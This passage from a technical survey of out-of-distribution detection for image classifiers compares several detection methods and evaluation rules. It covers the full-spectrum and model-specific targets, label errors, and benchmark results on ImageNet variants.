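- It steers the image towards a new label, such as "airliner", but leaves out the background region.

The classifier then trains on the original images and the outliers together. As in outlier exposure, it learns to give the outliers low-confidence predictions. An additional loss reduces the information that the features of each outlier share with those of its source image, so the network has to represent what changed. At test time, SONA uses the energy score.

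With ImageNet-200 as the known classes, SONA reached a near-OOD AUROC of 88.5%, about six points above other methods that generate outliers. This figure measures detection of new classes, so it can't be compared with full-spectrum results, which also depend on how the detector scores covariate-shifted images. The outliers share the style of the training photographs, so they don't directly train the detector to accept sketches. SONA also needs a diffusion model, a list of labels outside the known classes, and computing time to generate the outliers and retrain the classifier.

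### Using language to define the content

A caption can name an object without describing its style, so text offers another way to specify content. LSA, the method of Lu and colleagues, builds on CLIP's shared feature space for images and text. Lu and colleagues observed that ordinary and covariate-shifted images of a class agree more closely near the centre of the class than at its edges. LSA exploits this in four steps:

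1. It fits a bell curve to the CLIP image features of each class, using 500 training images per class.
2. It draws about 10,000 artificial feature vectors from each curve and keeps the most probable one as a typical example and the least probable one as an outlier.
3. It learns a text prompt for each class and a set of negative prompts that belong to no class. Training pulls the typical examples and 16 real images per class towards the class prompts and pulls the outliers towards the negative prompts. Two further losses keep the typical examples from favouring any one negative prompt and push the two sets of prompts apart.
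4. It compares a new image with both sets of prompts.

The score is a difference of two energies:

S(x) = log Σₖ exp(sₖ) − log Σⱼ exp(nⱼ)

Here sₖ is the image's similarity to the prompt for class k, and nⱼ is its similarity to negative prompt j.

LSA and the augmentation methods were tested on the same full-spectrum version of ImageNet-1K, so their AUROCs can be set side by side:

| Method | Network | Near | Far |
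|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | ResNet-50 | 60.8 | 72.3 |
| ASH | ResNet-50 | 60.5 | 86.8 |
| AugMix with SHE | ResNet-50 | 69.7 | 83.1 |
| MCM | CLIP | 58.1 | 82.6 |
| LoCoOp | CLIP | 59.3 | 84.0 |
| LSA | CLIP | 78.2 | 86.9 |

Lu and colleagues emphasise that LSA beats LoCoOp, the strongest CLIP-based competitor, by 18.9 points on near-OOD images. LSA's lead over AugMix with SHE, a stronger baseline, is 8.6 points. On far-OOD images, LSA and ASH are practically tied. CLIP's pre-training data may have included many drawings and cartoons, which would make some of the covariate shift more familiar. That alone can't explain LSA's lead, though, because MCM also uses CLIP and does worse than MSP on near-OOD images.

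LSA's two figures come from two versions of the score. Lu and colleagues add the MCM score, which measures an image's similarity to the best-matching class prompt, for near-OOD images and leave it out for far-OOD images. A user can't know in advance which kind will arrive. On ImageNet-200, the version with MCM had AUROCs of 85.4% for near-OOD images and 88.5% for far-OOD images, and the version without it had 82.4% and 91.0%. Either version would be good, but neither has the best figure for both kinds of image.

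An ablation on the same benchmark supports the idea behind the typical examples. Replacing them with the features of ordinary training images lowered near-OOD AUROC from 85.4% to 82.2% but raised far-OOD AUROC from 91.0% to 91.5%. Lu and colleagues conclude that details of appearance help detect far-OOD images. Even without the typical examples, the method scored 12 points higher than LoCoOp on near-OOD images, so most of its improvement over LoCoOp comes from the rest of the design.

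### Checking an object's parts

Language can also describe the parts of an object. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this to detect new objects that resemble known ones as a whole but differ in a part or in how the parts fit together. Their method, CoOD, requires no training of the classifier. A language model lists the visible parts of each class, such as the rim, body, handle and base of a cup. CoOD locates each part in the image, blurs everything else, and has CLIP compare what remains with the name of the part. Its score has two terms:

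S(x) = CSS(x) + α · CCS(x)

The component shift score (CSS) multiplies CLIP's probability for a class by the average probability of its parts, then takes the highest value over all classes. The compositional consistency score (CCS) compares the arrangement of the parts with that in 1% of the training images. It matches small patches of the new image to patches of a training image and finds the shift, rotation and stretching that best align them. A handle inside a cup instead of on its side would align badly and lower the score.

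CoOD's gains are largest when the known and new classes are closely related. In a test with some bird species as known classes and others as new ones, its FPR95 was 22.7%, while every existing detector tested was above 70%. In a separate experiment with hand-annotated bird parts, adding the first part, such as the head, raised AUROC from 75.4% to 95.8%. AUROC was 96.6% with four parts and 95.9% with twelve.

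In the most relevant test for full-spectrum detection, the images to accept were all covariate-shifted, including sketches, renditions and difficult photographs from 314 ImageNet classes. The images to reject were ordinary ImageNet photographs of the other 686 classes. A score that followed style would do worse than chance here, because the known objects look unusual and the new ones look familiar. CoOD reached an AUROC of 79.6%, compared with 69.0% for the next-best method and 61.3% for the maximum logit. This is strong evidence that CoOD relies on content, though it still accepted 58% of the new objects at the threshold that accepts 95% of the known ones.

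CoOD's advantage was less clear on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and against cluttered backgrounds. With plain CLIP and 104 classes, CoOD's AUROC of 93.6% was below ODIN's 95.1%, although its FPR95 was slightly better. Neither test uses the same images as OpenOOD's full-spectrum benchmark, so these figures can't be added to the table above.

CoOD needs a list of parts for every class and some stored training images, but its main drawback is speed. It processed about 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for MCM on the same machine. A fast version that skips the separate analysis of each part runs at 85 images per second, but its AUROC was 68.3% on the test with only covariate-shifted known objects, which erased CoOD's whole lead over the next-best method. CoOD would suit a person reviewing a few images without time pressure better than a car reacting to a video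 feed.

### Learning from the images met in use

The remaining methods use unlabelled images from the place where the classifier works. DART, the detector of Lee and colleagues that tracks one average for known images and another for new ones, adjusts continuously while the classifier itself stays fixed. It uses MSP to split the first batch into two groups and averages the features of each. If d₁ is a later image's distance from the known average and d₂ its distance from the new one, its score is

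S(x) = d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

An image at distance 3 from the known average and 6 from the new one scores 6/9, or 0.67. After each batch, DART splits the images again by this score, discards outliers, and moves both averages slightly towards the averages of the current groups. It does this at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because blur and noise damage different layers.

If the first split is poor, the two averages may end up swapped and stay that way. DART therefore checks them against MSP at regular intervals and swaps them back if necessary. Without this check, detection collapsed under one type of noise on CIFAR-100.

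On corrupted ImageNet images, DART had an average FPR95 of 19.2%, compared with 59.3% for the next-best method, ODIN. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it had the lowest FPR95, but its AUROC of 77.7% was below the 83.6% of OODD, another method that adapts during use. These are not full-spectrum results, because the novel-class images were corrupted too. Lee and colleagues also tested batches that mixed clean and noisy images, which is closer to a full-spectrum test. On these batches, DART's AUROC was 93.9%, ten points above the next-best method.

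DART needs neither text nor training data, but the new objects in its stream must form a recognisable group. When the researchers mixed all five novel-class datasets, its AUROC fell to 68.1%. They also acknowledge that very unequal numbers of known and new images can distort the averages, although tracking remained reliable with a better initialisation when only 1% of the images were new.

SCONE retrains the classifier on unlabelled images from use. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, model these images as a mixture:

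P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) · P_in + π_c · P_covariate + π_s · P_semantic

Here π_c is the share of covariate-shifted images and π_s is the share of novel-class images. The method receives no labels showing which group an image belongs to.

An earlier method, WOODS, trains the network to reject as many unlabelled images as possible while still accepting and correctly classifying nearly all the labelled training images. This works if the only unusual images in the unlabelled set are of new objects. If the set also contains known objects in snow, WOODS learns to reject those images too, and its classifier becomes unsure about them. SCONE uses the energy score with a cut-off of 0 and adds a margin, m, requiring nearly all the labelled images to score above m rather than just above 0. Snowy images with similar features should then score higher too.

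Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes. Suppose that every covariate-shifted image lies within a distance δ of an ordinary image of the same class in feature space. Suppose also that the difference f between the two logits changes by at most L per unit of distance. The classifier will then label every covariate-shifted image correctly if

m > log 2 + L·δ/2

With L = 2 and δ = 3, the margin m has to exceed about 3.7, so that a score above m makes |f| larger than L·δ and moving a distance δ can't change the sign of f. The theorem also states that the detector accepts these images, but this is trivial because the proof sets the two logits to f/2 and −f/2. The energy score therefore never falls below log 2, and a detector with a cut-off of 0 would accept every input, including new objects.

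The experiments show that the margin helps the classifier at a cost to detection. Bai and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the labelled data and an unlabelled mixture that was half noisy CIFAR-10 images and one-tenth house numbers:

| Margin m | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 on house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| 20 | 84.6% | 19.0% |

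Ordinary training reached 75.1% accuracy on the noisy images, so WOODS made the classifier much worse and SCONE made it better. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from WOODS's 44.5% to 65.3%, but also raised FPR95 from 10.5% to 27.1%. When the unlabelled data contained no covariate-shifted images, the margin barely changed accuracy.

Unlabelled deployment data have a practical advantage over collected outliers. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out that outliers collected in advance may not resemble the new objects that appear in deployment, and that someone has to remove known classes from them. It also describes a framework that combines training on unlabelled deployment data with active learning, in which people label selected images. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) extends the approach to shifts that develop over time.

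SCONE's test is favourable in one respect, because the new objects in the test come from the same dataset as those in the unlabelled mixture. A hospital or car maker could gather such data for problems that recur, but the results don't show how SCONE would handle kinds of object missing from the mixture.

Its figures also can't be compared with full-spectrum results. Bai and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary test images alone and used the noisy images only to measure the classifier's accuracy, so a detector could reject every noisy image without changing any number in the table. The table does include the classifier's accuracy on those images, which a full-spectrum AUROC doesn't measure.

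## Model-specific detection: reject what this classifier gets wrong

Under the full-spectrum rule, an image's class alone settles whether the detector should accept it, so the test can't show how many of the accepted answers are wrong. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, base the target on the classifier's answer instead. For a classifier f and an image x with true label y, the target is

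z = +1 if f(x) = y, and z = −1 if f(x) ≠ y

The detector should accept the image if z is +1 and reject it if z is −1. A novel-class image always gets −1 because its true label isn't one the classifier can predict. A pencil sketch or an ordinary photograph of a dog gets +1 if the classifier calls it a dog and −1 if it calls it a wolf.

Averly and Chao argue that it is risky to accept all covariate-shifted images and wasteful to reject them all, because classifiers differ in how many they label correctly. For example, a ResNet-50 correctly labels 36.2% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, while a CLIP model correctly labels 60.6%.

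Two other groups had already proposed the same target in November 2022. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, want a detector to reject an image when the classifier's answer differs from what a person would expect, and they use the dataset's labels to represent that expectation. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, call this target the failure label. They point out that many OOD papers say their purpose is to catch the classifier's errors, but then test against a label that doesn't depend on the classifier's answer. *TrustLoRA* (2025) uses the same rule and calls it "failure detection", and work on runtime monitors calls the inputs to reject "out-of-model-scope".

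*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) explicitly takes the opposing view and separates the detector from the classifier. Its detector rejects any input from outside the training distribution because the classifier's answer may be unreliable there. It doesn't try to predict whether the classifier will get a particular input wrong.

Li and colleagues object that logit scores measure uncertainty about the known classes, not novelty. This matters less if the goal is to catch the classifier's errors rather than to detect novelty, since uncertain predictions are more often wrong.

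### Five groups and one threshold

The rule divides the test images into five groups:

| Group | Example | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ID | Dog photograph labelled "dog" | Accept |
| Wrong ID | Dog photograph labelled "wolf" | Reject |
| Correct covariate-shifted | Dog sketch labelled "dog" | Accept |
| Wrong covariate-shifted | Dog sketch labelled "horse" | Reject |
| Novel-class | Accordion with any label | Reject |

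Averly and Chao report results for these groups separately. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the correct ID images, then measure the share of wrong ID images and the share of novel-class images that the detector accepts. For covariate-shifted images they use the F1 score, which combines two shares:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision is the share of accepted covariate-shifted images that the classifier labels correctly. Recall is the share of correctly labelled covariate-shifted images that the detector accepts. Suppose the classifier labels 120 of 300 sketches correctly, and the detector accepts 100 of those 120 and 60 of the other 180. Precision is then 100/160 (62.5%), recall is 100/120 (83.3%), and F1 is 71.4%.

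Unlike the full-spectrum threshold, this one requires no covariate-shifted images, so a user can set it with ordinary labelled test data. But it doesn't guarantee that any particular share of correctly classified sketches will pass. If they tend to score lower than photographs, recall will fall well below 95%.

Leaving misclassified ID images out of the 95% can change the results considerably. In the worked example from the first section, the detector accepted 40% of the novel-class images because the cut-off had to stay below 5, the score of one ID image. If the classifier had mislabelled that image and the one that scored 2, the cut-off could rise to just below 9, and the detector would accept no novel-class images.

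Real differences are smaller but can still change the ranking of detectors. Zhu and colleagues compared MSP with GradNorm on a ResNet-50, averaging over four novel-class datasets. MSP's FPR95 was 27.5 points worse than GradNorm's when the ID group contained all the ImageNet test images, and 16.6 points better when the group contained only those the classifier labelled correctly.

When Jaeger and colleagues test detection of new classes, they instead remove the ID images that the classifier gets wrong, because a detector shouldn't earn credit for accepting them, and penalising it for doing so would draw attention away from the new classes.

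### The other rules as special cases

Averly and Chao show that the older rules agree with theirs under certain assumptions about the classifier or the test data. Rejecting all covariate-shifted images, as Generalized ODIN does, is right if the classifier labels every ID image correctly and every covariate-shifted image wrongly. Full-spectrum detection is right if the classifier labels every image in both groups correctly.

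A test with 1,000 images shows what happens when these assumptions fail. Of 500 ID images, the classifier labels 400 correctly. Of 300 covariate-shifted images, it labels 120 correctly. The other 200 images show new classes. The table gives the results of a detector that follows each rule perfectly:

| Rule | When it agrees with the model-specific rule | Accepted | Right among accepted | Right answers rejected |
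|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No errors on ID images, no covariate-shifted images | 500 | 80% | No target for shifted images |
| Selective classification with OOD data | No covariate-shifted images | 400 | 100% | No target for shifted images |
| Reject all covariate shift | No errors on ID images, only errors on shifted ones | 500 | 80% | 120 |
| Full-spectrum | No errors on ID or shifted images | 800 | 65% | 0 |
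| Model-specific | Always | 520 | 100% | 0 |

The first two rules don't specify whether to accept the 300 covariate-shifted images. The full-spectrum detector accepts them all and lets through 280 wrong answers, 180 of them on shifted images. The detector that rejects them all lets through just the 100 wrong answers on ID images.

Now suppose a better classifier labels 210 of the covariate-shifted images correctly and does as well as before on the rest. The full-spectrum detector still accepts 800 images, and the classifier is now right on 76% of them. The detector that rejects all covariate shift still accepts 500, but now rejects 210 images that the classifier labels correctly. Only the model-specific target changes, from 520 images to 610.

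Switching to the better classifier also reverses the order of the two fixed policies on Outlier-Aware Accuracy, a related measure from Wang, Vaze and Han. It gives credit for accepted images that the classifier labels correctly and for rejected OOD images that it gets wrong. They average it over many thresholds, but one can also calculate it for a single set of decisions. With the first classifier, rejecting all covariate shift scores 78% and full-spectrum detection scores 72%. With the better one, they score 69% and 81%.

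These detectors are assumed to be perfect, which favors the model-specific rule because its target is so hard to meet. If a classifier has only two classes and every image belongs to one of them, the correct label for any image rejected by a perfect model-specific detector is the class the classifier didn't choose. Building such a detector would therefore be as hard as building a perfect classifier. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) adopt the rule for photographs taken under difficult conditions, but remark that it "does not provide a solution".

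### Different classifiers, different tests

Researchers can compare detectors that run on different classifiers when the target is fixed, but not when it is model-specific. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) observe in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that each classifier makes its own errors and so creates its own detection problem. They conclude that AUROCs for error detection are not comparable between classifiers, whereas AUROCs for novelty detection often are, because every classifier is tested on the same images with the same targets.

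The problem is worse if the detector changes the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues point out that making the classifier less accurate can add errors that are easy to detect, which may raise the method's AUROC. Suppose a classifier makes 10 errors on 100 images, and its detector has an AUROC of 80%. A modified version makes 10 more errors, all of which score below every correct answer. If the detector separates the original errors as well as before, its AUROC rises to 90%, the average of 80% for the original errors and 100% for the new ones, although accuracy has dropped from 90% to 80%.

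The F1 score has a similar flaw. A detector that accepts every input has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the classifier's accuracy a, so its F1 is 2a/(1 + a). For the two classifiers in the worked example, that is 57% and 82%, a 25-point difference due entirely to the classifier.

The simplest remedy is to keep the classifier fixed and compare only post-hoc detectors. Averly and Chao do this for each classifier they test. They exclude ReAct because capping the features can change the classifier's answers, and therefore which inputs the detector should reject. A user could avoid that by using the capped features only for the score and the original features for the answer.

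Comparing whole systems requires a measure that includes the classifier's accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages the error rate among accepted images over all thresholds, so lower is better. For example, if the classifier gets one of three images wrong and the detector gives that image the lowest score, the error rates for accepting one, two and three images are 0, 0 and 1/3, which average 0.11. If the detector gives it the second-highest score, the error rates are 0, 1/2 and 1/3, which average 0.28. A classifier with no errors would get 0 with any detector, so making the classifier worse to make its errors easier to find doesn't improve the result. Ashukha and colleagues suggest a similar curve that plots accuracy against the number of rejected images.

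In *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), the AUROC for error detection was almost unrelated to accuracy across 484 ImageNet classifiers, with a rank correlation of 0.03. The classifier with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. This suggests that, among ordinary classifiers, the metric doesn't generally favour weak ones, but it doesn't make their AUROCs comparable.

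A detection target that depends on the classifier is an advantage for a user who has already chosen one. Krumpl and colleagues found that a detector's performance depends heavily on how the network was trained, so a ranking of detectors obtained on another network may not apply to the user's network anyway. The user has to repeat the test after each retraining, but can reuse the same labelled images.

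### Right by luck

The rule accepts a right answer even if the classifier had no good basis for it. If ink completely hides a skin lesion, a classifier that has to choose between "malignant" and "benign" will still be right about half the time. Anthony and colleagues would discard all of these answers, including the right ones.

In practice, the rule doesn't favour such guesses as much as its definition suggests. A detector sees only the image and the classifier's response to it, so it can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. The best it can do is to rank images by the probability that the answer is right:

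S(x) = P(f(x) = y | x)

For a hidden lesion, this probability is about 50%, the lowest that a sensible two-class classifier can have. The detector would therefore reject these images first, as Anthony and colleagues want.

Lucky guesses distort the measured result. Suppose a test has 100 clear images, all labelled correctly, and 100 images with hidden lesions, half of them labelled correctly by luck. The ideal detector scores every clear image above every image with a hidden lesion, but can't separate the hidden-lesion images from each other. It correctly ranks all 5,000 pairs of an error and a clear image, but only half of the 2,500 pairs of an error and a lucky guess. Its AUROC is therefore only 6,250/7,500, or 83.3%. With a thousand classes, lucky guesses would be rare and would lower the AUROC much less.

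A graded target can reduce this noise. ConfidNet, which Jaeger and colleagues test, learns to predict the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. If the classifier assigns "malignant" a probability of 52%, the graded target is 0.52 for a malignant lesion and 0.48 for a benign one, while the model-specific target jumps from +1 to −1. This works only if the classifier's confidence is suitably low. At 99% confidence, the graded target jumps from 0.99 to 0.01, almost its full range.

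A classifier can also correctly label images that people struggle to recognise. Baek and colleagues displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen and took 202,000 photographs of them under different lighting and camera settings, some of which lost essential visual features. With the room lights on and the camera settings that suited it best, a ResNet-50 labelled 79.0% of the photographs correctly, including some so pale that people would struggle to see what they showed. Guessing among the test's 200 classes could not produce that accuracy. A rejection rule based on human judgement would discard many of these correct answers.

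Correct answers that come from a consistent but irrelevant cue are harder to deal with than lucky ones. If a classifier exploited the flaw in the COVID benchmark by labeling every unfamiliar-looking X-ray "infected", the model-specific rule would count its answers on the covariate-shifted X-rays as acceptable, and a detector could get full credit for accepting them. Only a test set that also includes uninfected patients from the new hospitals would expose the problem.

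### Wrong, incomplete and disputed labels

If the label y is wrong, the target can be wrong too. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measures how often apparent classifier errors are actually label errors, using new annotations of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which serve as its test set. About 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among images that one ResNet-50 appears to misclassify, and to 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in the main comparison appear to misclassify.

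These figures imply errors in both directions. The ResNet-50 appears to misclassify about a quarter of the images, so misclassified images with wrong labels make up about 7% of the whole set. Another 4% or so of the set has wrong labels that the classifier also predicts. The model-specific rule counts these predictions as correct and penalises a detector for rejecting the images.

The 7% are less of a problem than they seem, because the classifier can be wrong even when the label is too. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the source of the new annotations, tested ten recent models on images that show a listed class but have a wrong original label. The models named a class that was present in only 29% to 46% of cases. If the ResNet-50 does no better, the target is still correct for most of the 7%.

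Many labels are also incomplete. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of the images have several valid labels, and 3.8% show none of the thousand classes. One picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a T-shirt. A classifier that predicts "desk" is right, but under the model-specific rule the detector should reject the picture.

Volkov and colleagues count an answer as correct if it matches any valid label. Applied to detection, with L(x) as the set of valid labels for image x, this becomes

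z = +1 if f(x) ∈ L(x), and z = −1 otherwise

This also covers images of new classes, for which L(x) is empty. The correction raised the accuracy of conventionally trained classifiers by at most 1.2 points and that of multimodal language models by 5 to 6. Many targets could still have changed for the conventional classifiers, because answers that became right or wrong partly cancel out in the accuracy, but all of them affect the detector's test.

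Datasets derived from ImageNet have the same problem, including all four that Averly and Chao use for covariate shift. Volkov and colleagues estimate that ImageNet-V2 has wrong labels on at least 436 of its 10,000 images, ImageNet-A on at least 433 of 7,500, ImageNet-R on at least 456 of 30,000 and ImageNet-Sketch on at least 2,861 of 50,889. These estimates assume that the two models used to make them behave the same way on these datasets as on ImageNet.

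Full-spectrum detection is less sensitive to labelling errors than model-specific detection. If someone has labelled a dog "wolf", the full-spectrum target is still correct because both are known classes, but the model-specific target may be wrong. Both rules are affected when images that are supposed to show only novel classes contain known objects. Guo cites an inspection of ImageNet-O, one of Averly and Chao's novel-class datasets, that found a known class in 20% of the images.

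For some tasks, no relabelling can produce a single correct answer. In VQA v2, a dataset of questions about pictures, ten people answered each question. Guo calls the official answer disputed if fewer than half of them gave it. For such questions, the comparison f(x) = y counts other people's reasonable answers as errors. The target could instead be the share of people who agree with the model's answer, or any answer that enough people gave could count as correct. Either way, someone has to decide how much agreement is enough, so the target depends on that decision as well as on the classifier. Averly and Chao define their rule only for classification into fixed classes, so these tasks fall outside its scope and don't show that it is wrong for classification.

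### When some errors cost more than others

The target −1 covers both missed cancers and false alarms. *CheXbreak* (2021) shows that this matters for chest X-rays, because the usefulness of a diagnosis depends on whether the patient has the disease, while the AUROC for error detection doesn't. Even error detectors with an AUROC above 0.9 didn't necessarily improve disease prediction, and in one example, reversing the answers they flagged made the predictions worse.

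A cost for each kind of error would fix this. Let c(f(x), y) be the cost of answering f(x) when the truth is y, with no cost for a right answer, and let r be the cost of having a person review the image. The system should accept the answer if its expected cost is below the cost of review:

Σᵧ P(y | x) · c(f(x), y) < r

If every error has the same penalty c, this reduces to accepting an answer when its probability of being wrong is below r/c. The user then only needs images ranked by the probability of a right answer, which the model-specific rule encourages.

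Assigning different losses to different errors can reverse that ranking. Suppose a review has a loss of 1, a missed cancer 100 and a false alarm 5. A "benign" answer with a 4% chance of cancer has an expected loss of 4, so a doctor should review it. A "malignant" answer with a 10% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of only 0.5, so the system should accept it. The model-specific ranking puts the benign answer above the malignant one because it is more likely to be right, so no threshold on that ranking can accept the malignant answer and reject the benign one.

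The standard and full-spectrum rules also ignore how much harm different errors do. Reporting the five groups separately at least lets a user give more weight to errors on new classes than to errors on known ones, although a hospital would also need to separate missed cancers from false alarms. The harm from errors also affects the choice between the two fixed policies in the worked example. With the first classifier, accepting all 300 covariate-shifted images gives 120 right answers and 180 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. With the better classifier, that limit rises to 2.3 times as much.

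## What the model-specific experiments found

In 2023, Averly and Chao tested how well five existing scores follow the model-specific rule: MSP, the maximum logit, energy, ViM and GradNorm. They used six classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Three are ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers. The fourth is another ResNet-50, trained with a newer recipe from the TorchVision library that improves accuracy. The fifth, ViT-B/16, is a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The sixth, CLIP-ResNet-50, is a zero-shot CLIP model.

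The covariate-shifted images came from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. Eight other datasets supplied the novel classes. Unless stated otherwise, the thresholds in this study accept 95% of the ordinary test images that the classifier labels correctly. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover only 200 classes, so their thresholds were set using ordinary images of those classes.

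### Accepting or rejecting every rendition

ResNet-50 is 36.2% accurate on ImageNet-R, and CLIP-ResNet-50 is 60.6% accurate. Accepting every rendition would therefore let through 638 wrong answers per thousand images with ResNet-50 and 394 with CLIP-ResNet-50. Rejecting every rendition would discard all the correct answers.

MSP couldn't carry out the second policy anyway. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, it still accepted 71.6% of the renditions with ResNet-50 and 92.3% with CLIP-ResNet-50. The largest CLIP model in the study labels 87.7% of the renditions correctly, and MSP accepted 96.1% of them, slightly more than the 95% of ordinary images. MSP therefore gets worse at detecting covariate shift as CLIP gets better at labeling the shifted images, which is mostly good for a user who wants correct labels.

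No classifier is best on every kind of shift. CLIP-ResNet-50 is 24 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on renditions but 13 points less accurate on ImageNet-V2.

### Five scores on one ResNet-50

The table shows the percentage of ResNet-50's answers that each score accepted. A good score has high numbers in the "right" columns and low numbers in the "wrong" ones.

| Score | Ordinary, wrong | Renditions, right | Renditions, wrong | Sketches, right | Sketches, wrong |
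|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.7 | 85.8 | 34.2 | 80.1 | 34.1 |
| Maximum logit | 70.7 | 51.0 | 5.0 | 73.2 | 24.6 |
| Energy | 74.9 | 46.4 | 4.2 | 72.4 | 25.9 |
| ViM | 78.7 | 47.5 | 4.2 | 63.5 | 17.8 |
| GradNorm | 89.6 | 86.0 | 64.1 | 84.3 | 51.8 |

MSP is the best of the five methods at catching ResNet-50's errors on ordinary photographs, but it still accepts 61.7% of those errors. ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of these photographs correctly, and rejecting the ones with low MSP raises accuracy on the rest to only 83.1%. GradNorm accepts 89.6% of the errors and raises accuracy to 77.1%.

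On renditions, MSP errs mostly by accepting wrong answers, and energy errs mostly by rejecting right ones. Out of a thousand renditions, MSP accepts 311 right answers and 218 wrong ones, while energy accepts 168 right answers and 27 wrong ones. MSP has the higher F1, 69.8% against 60.4%, but 86% of the answers energy accepts are right, compared with 59% for MSP. At these thresholds, energy is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does more than about three-quarters as much harm as accepting a right one does good.

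The sketches and the ordinary photographs share a threshold, so their columns can be compared directly. MSP accepts correctly labelled sketches more often than misclassified photographs (80.1% against 61.7%). ViM accepts the misclassified photographs more often (78.7% against 63.5%), and Energy and GradNorm have the same fault to a lesser degree. Averly and Chao identify separating these two groups as the hard part of the task, because correctly classified shifted images and misclassified ordinary ones tend to have similar scores.

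They conclude that MSP generally does best on covariate-shifted images. It had the highest F1 on ImageNet-V2 with all six classifiers and on renditions with five. But on sketches, the maximum logit had a higher F1 than MSP with four of the six, including ResNet-50 (58.4% against 55.7%).

### New classes and the choice of threshold

No score wins on novel classes. With ResNet-50, the five scores accepted these percentages of the novel-class images:

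| Novel images | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | ViM | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Textures | 45.1 | 36.3 | 37.8 | 9.1 | 29.3 |
| Scenes (Places) | 48.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 | 72.4 | 44.8 |
| Scenes (SUN) | 45.4 | 38.8 | 41.2 | 69.7 | 33.8 |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 29.6 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 55.5 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet-O | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 79.2 | 94.4 |
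| ImageNet-21K, easy | 50.8 | 50.0 | 53.4 | 63.3 | 66.3 |
| ImageNet-21K, hard | 65.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 76.5 |

ViM and GradNorm each have the best result in three rows, and MSP and the maximum logit in one each. MSP is best on the hard ImageNet-21K classes, which resemble known classes in both content and style. GradNorm does best on scenes and on plants and animals, which come from other image collections, but has the worst result on both ImageNet-21K sets. This agrees with Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's earlier finding that newer scores no longer outperform MSP when new classes don't also differ in style.

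The choice of threshold greatly affects these comparisons. With a threshold that accepts 95% of all ordinary images, including the misclassified ones, MSP also accepts 71.6% of the Places images. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the correctly classified ones, that rate falls to 48.8%. GradNorm's rate falls only from 48.7% to 44.8%. Averaged over the eight datasets, GradNorm's lead over MSP shrinks from 17 points to 2.

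MSP gains more because it gives low scores to many misclassified images. It also rejects more ordinary photographs, about 13% instead of 5%, but ResNet-50 had misclassified roughly seven in ten of the rejected ones.

### Do better classifiers make errors easier to detect?

Averly and Chao report that F1 rises with the classifier's accuracy on the shifted images. They see this as a way to resolve the conflict between generalising to covariate shift and detecting it, because a more robust classifier would also make its remaining errors easier to find.

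Part of the trend is arithmetic, because accepting everything already gives an F1 of 2a/(1 + a) at accuracy a, as the previous section showed. The table compares this baseline with MSP on ImageNet-R, in per cent:

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1, accepting everything | F1, MSP | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 33.1 | 49.7 | 62.3 | 89.4 | 48.2 |
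| ResNet-50 | 36.2 | 53.2 | 69.8 | 85.8 | 34.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.3 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 86.2 | 33.6 |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 42.8 | 59.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 30.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 44.0 | 61.1 | 78.9 | 81.0 | 19.0 |
| CLIP-ResNet-50 | 60.6 | 75.5 | 80.3 | 93.9 | 61.7 |

MSP adds 16.6 points to the baseline for ResNet-50 but only 4.8 for CLIP-ResNet-50. The last two columns, which don't depend on how many answers are right, also show that MSP works less well with CLIP. If MSP had accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers from CLIP as from ResNet-50, its F1 with CLIP would have been 82.5% instead of the measured 80.3%. CLIP's errors are therefore harder to detect than ResNet-50's at these thresholds, even though MSP's F1 is more than ten points higher with CLIP.

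The claim is better supported among the five classifiers trained on ImageNet. From ResNet-18 to ViT-B/16, the share of wrong answers accepted falls from 48.2% to 19.0%, while the share of right answers accepted falls only from 89.4% to 81.0%. Detection does improve, but this comparison covers only five classifiers, which differ in design and training as well as in accuracy.

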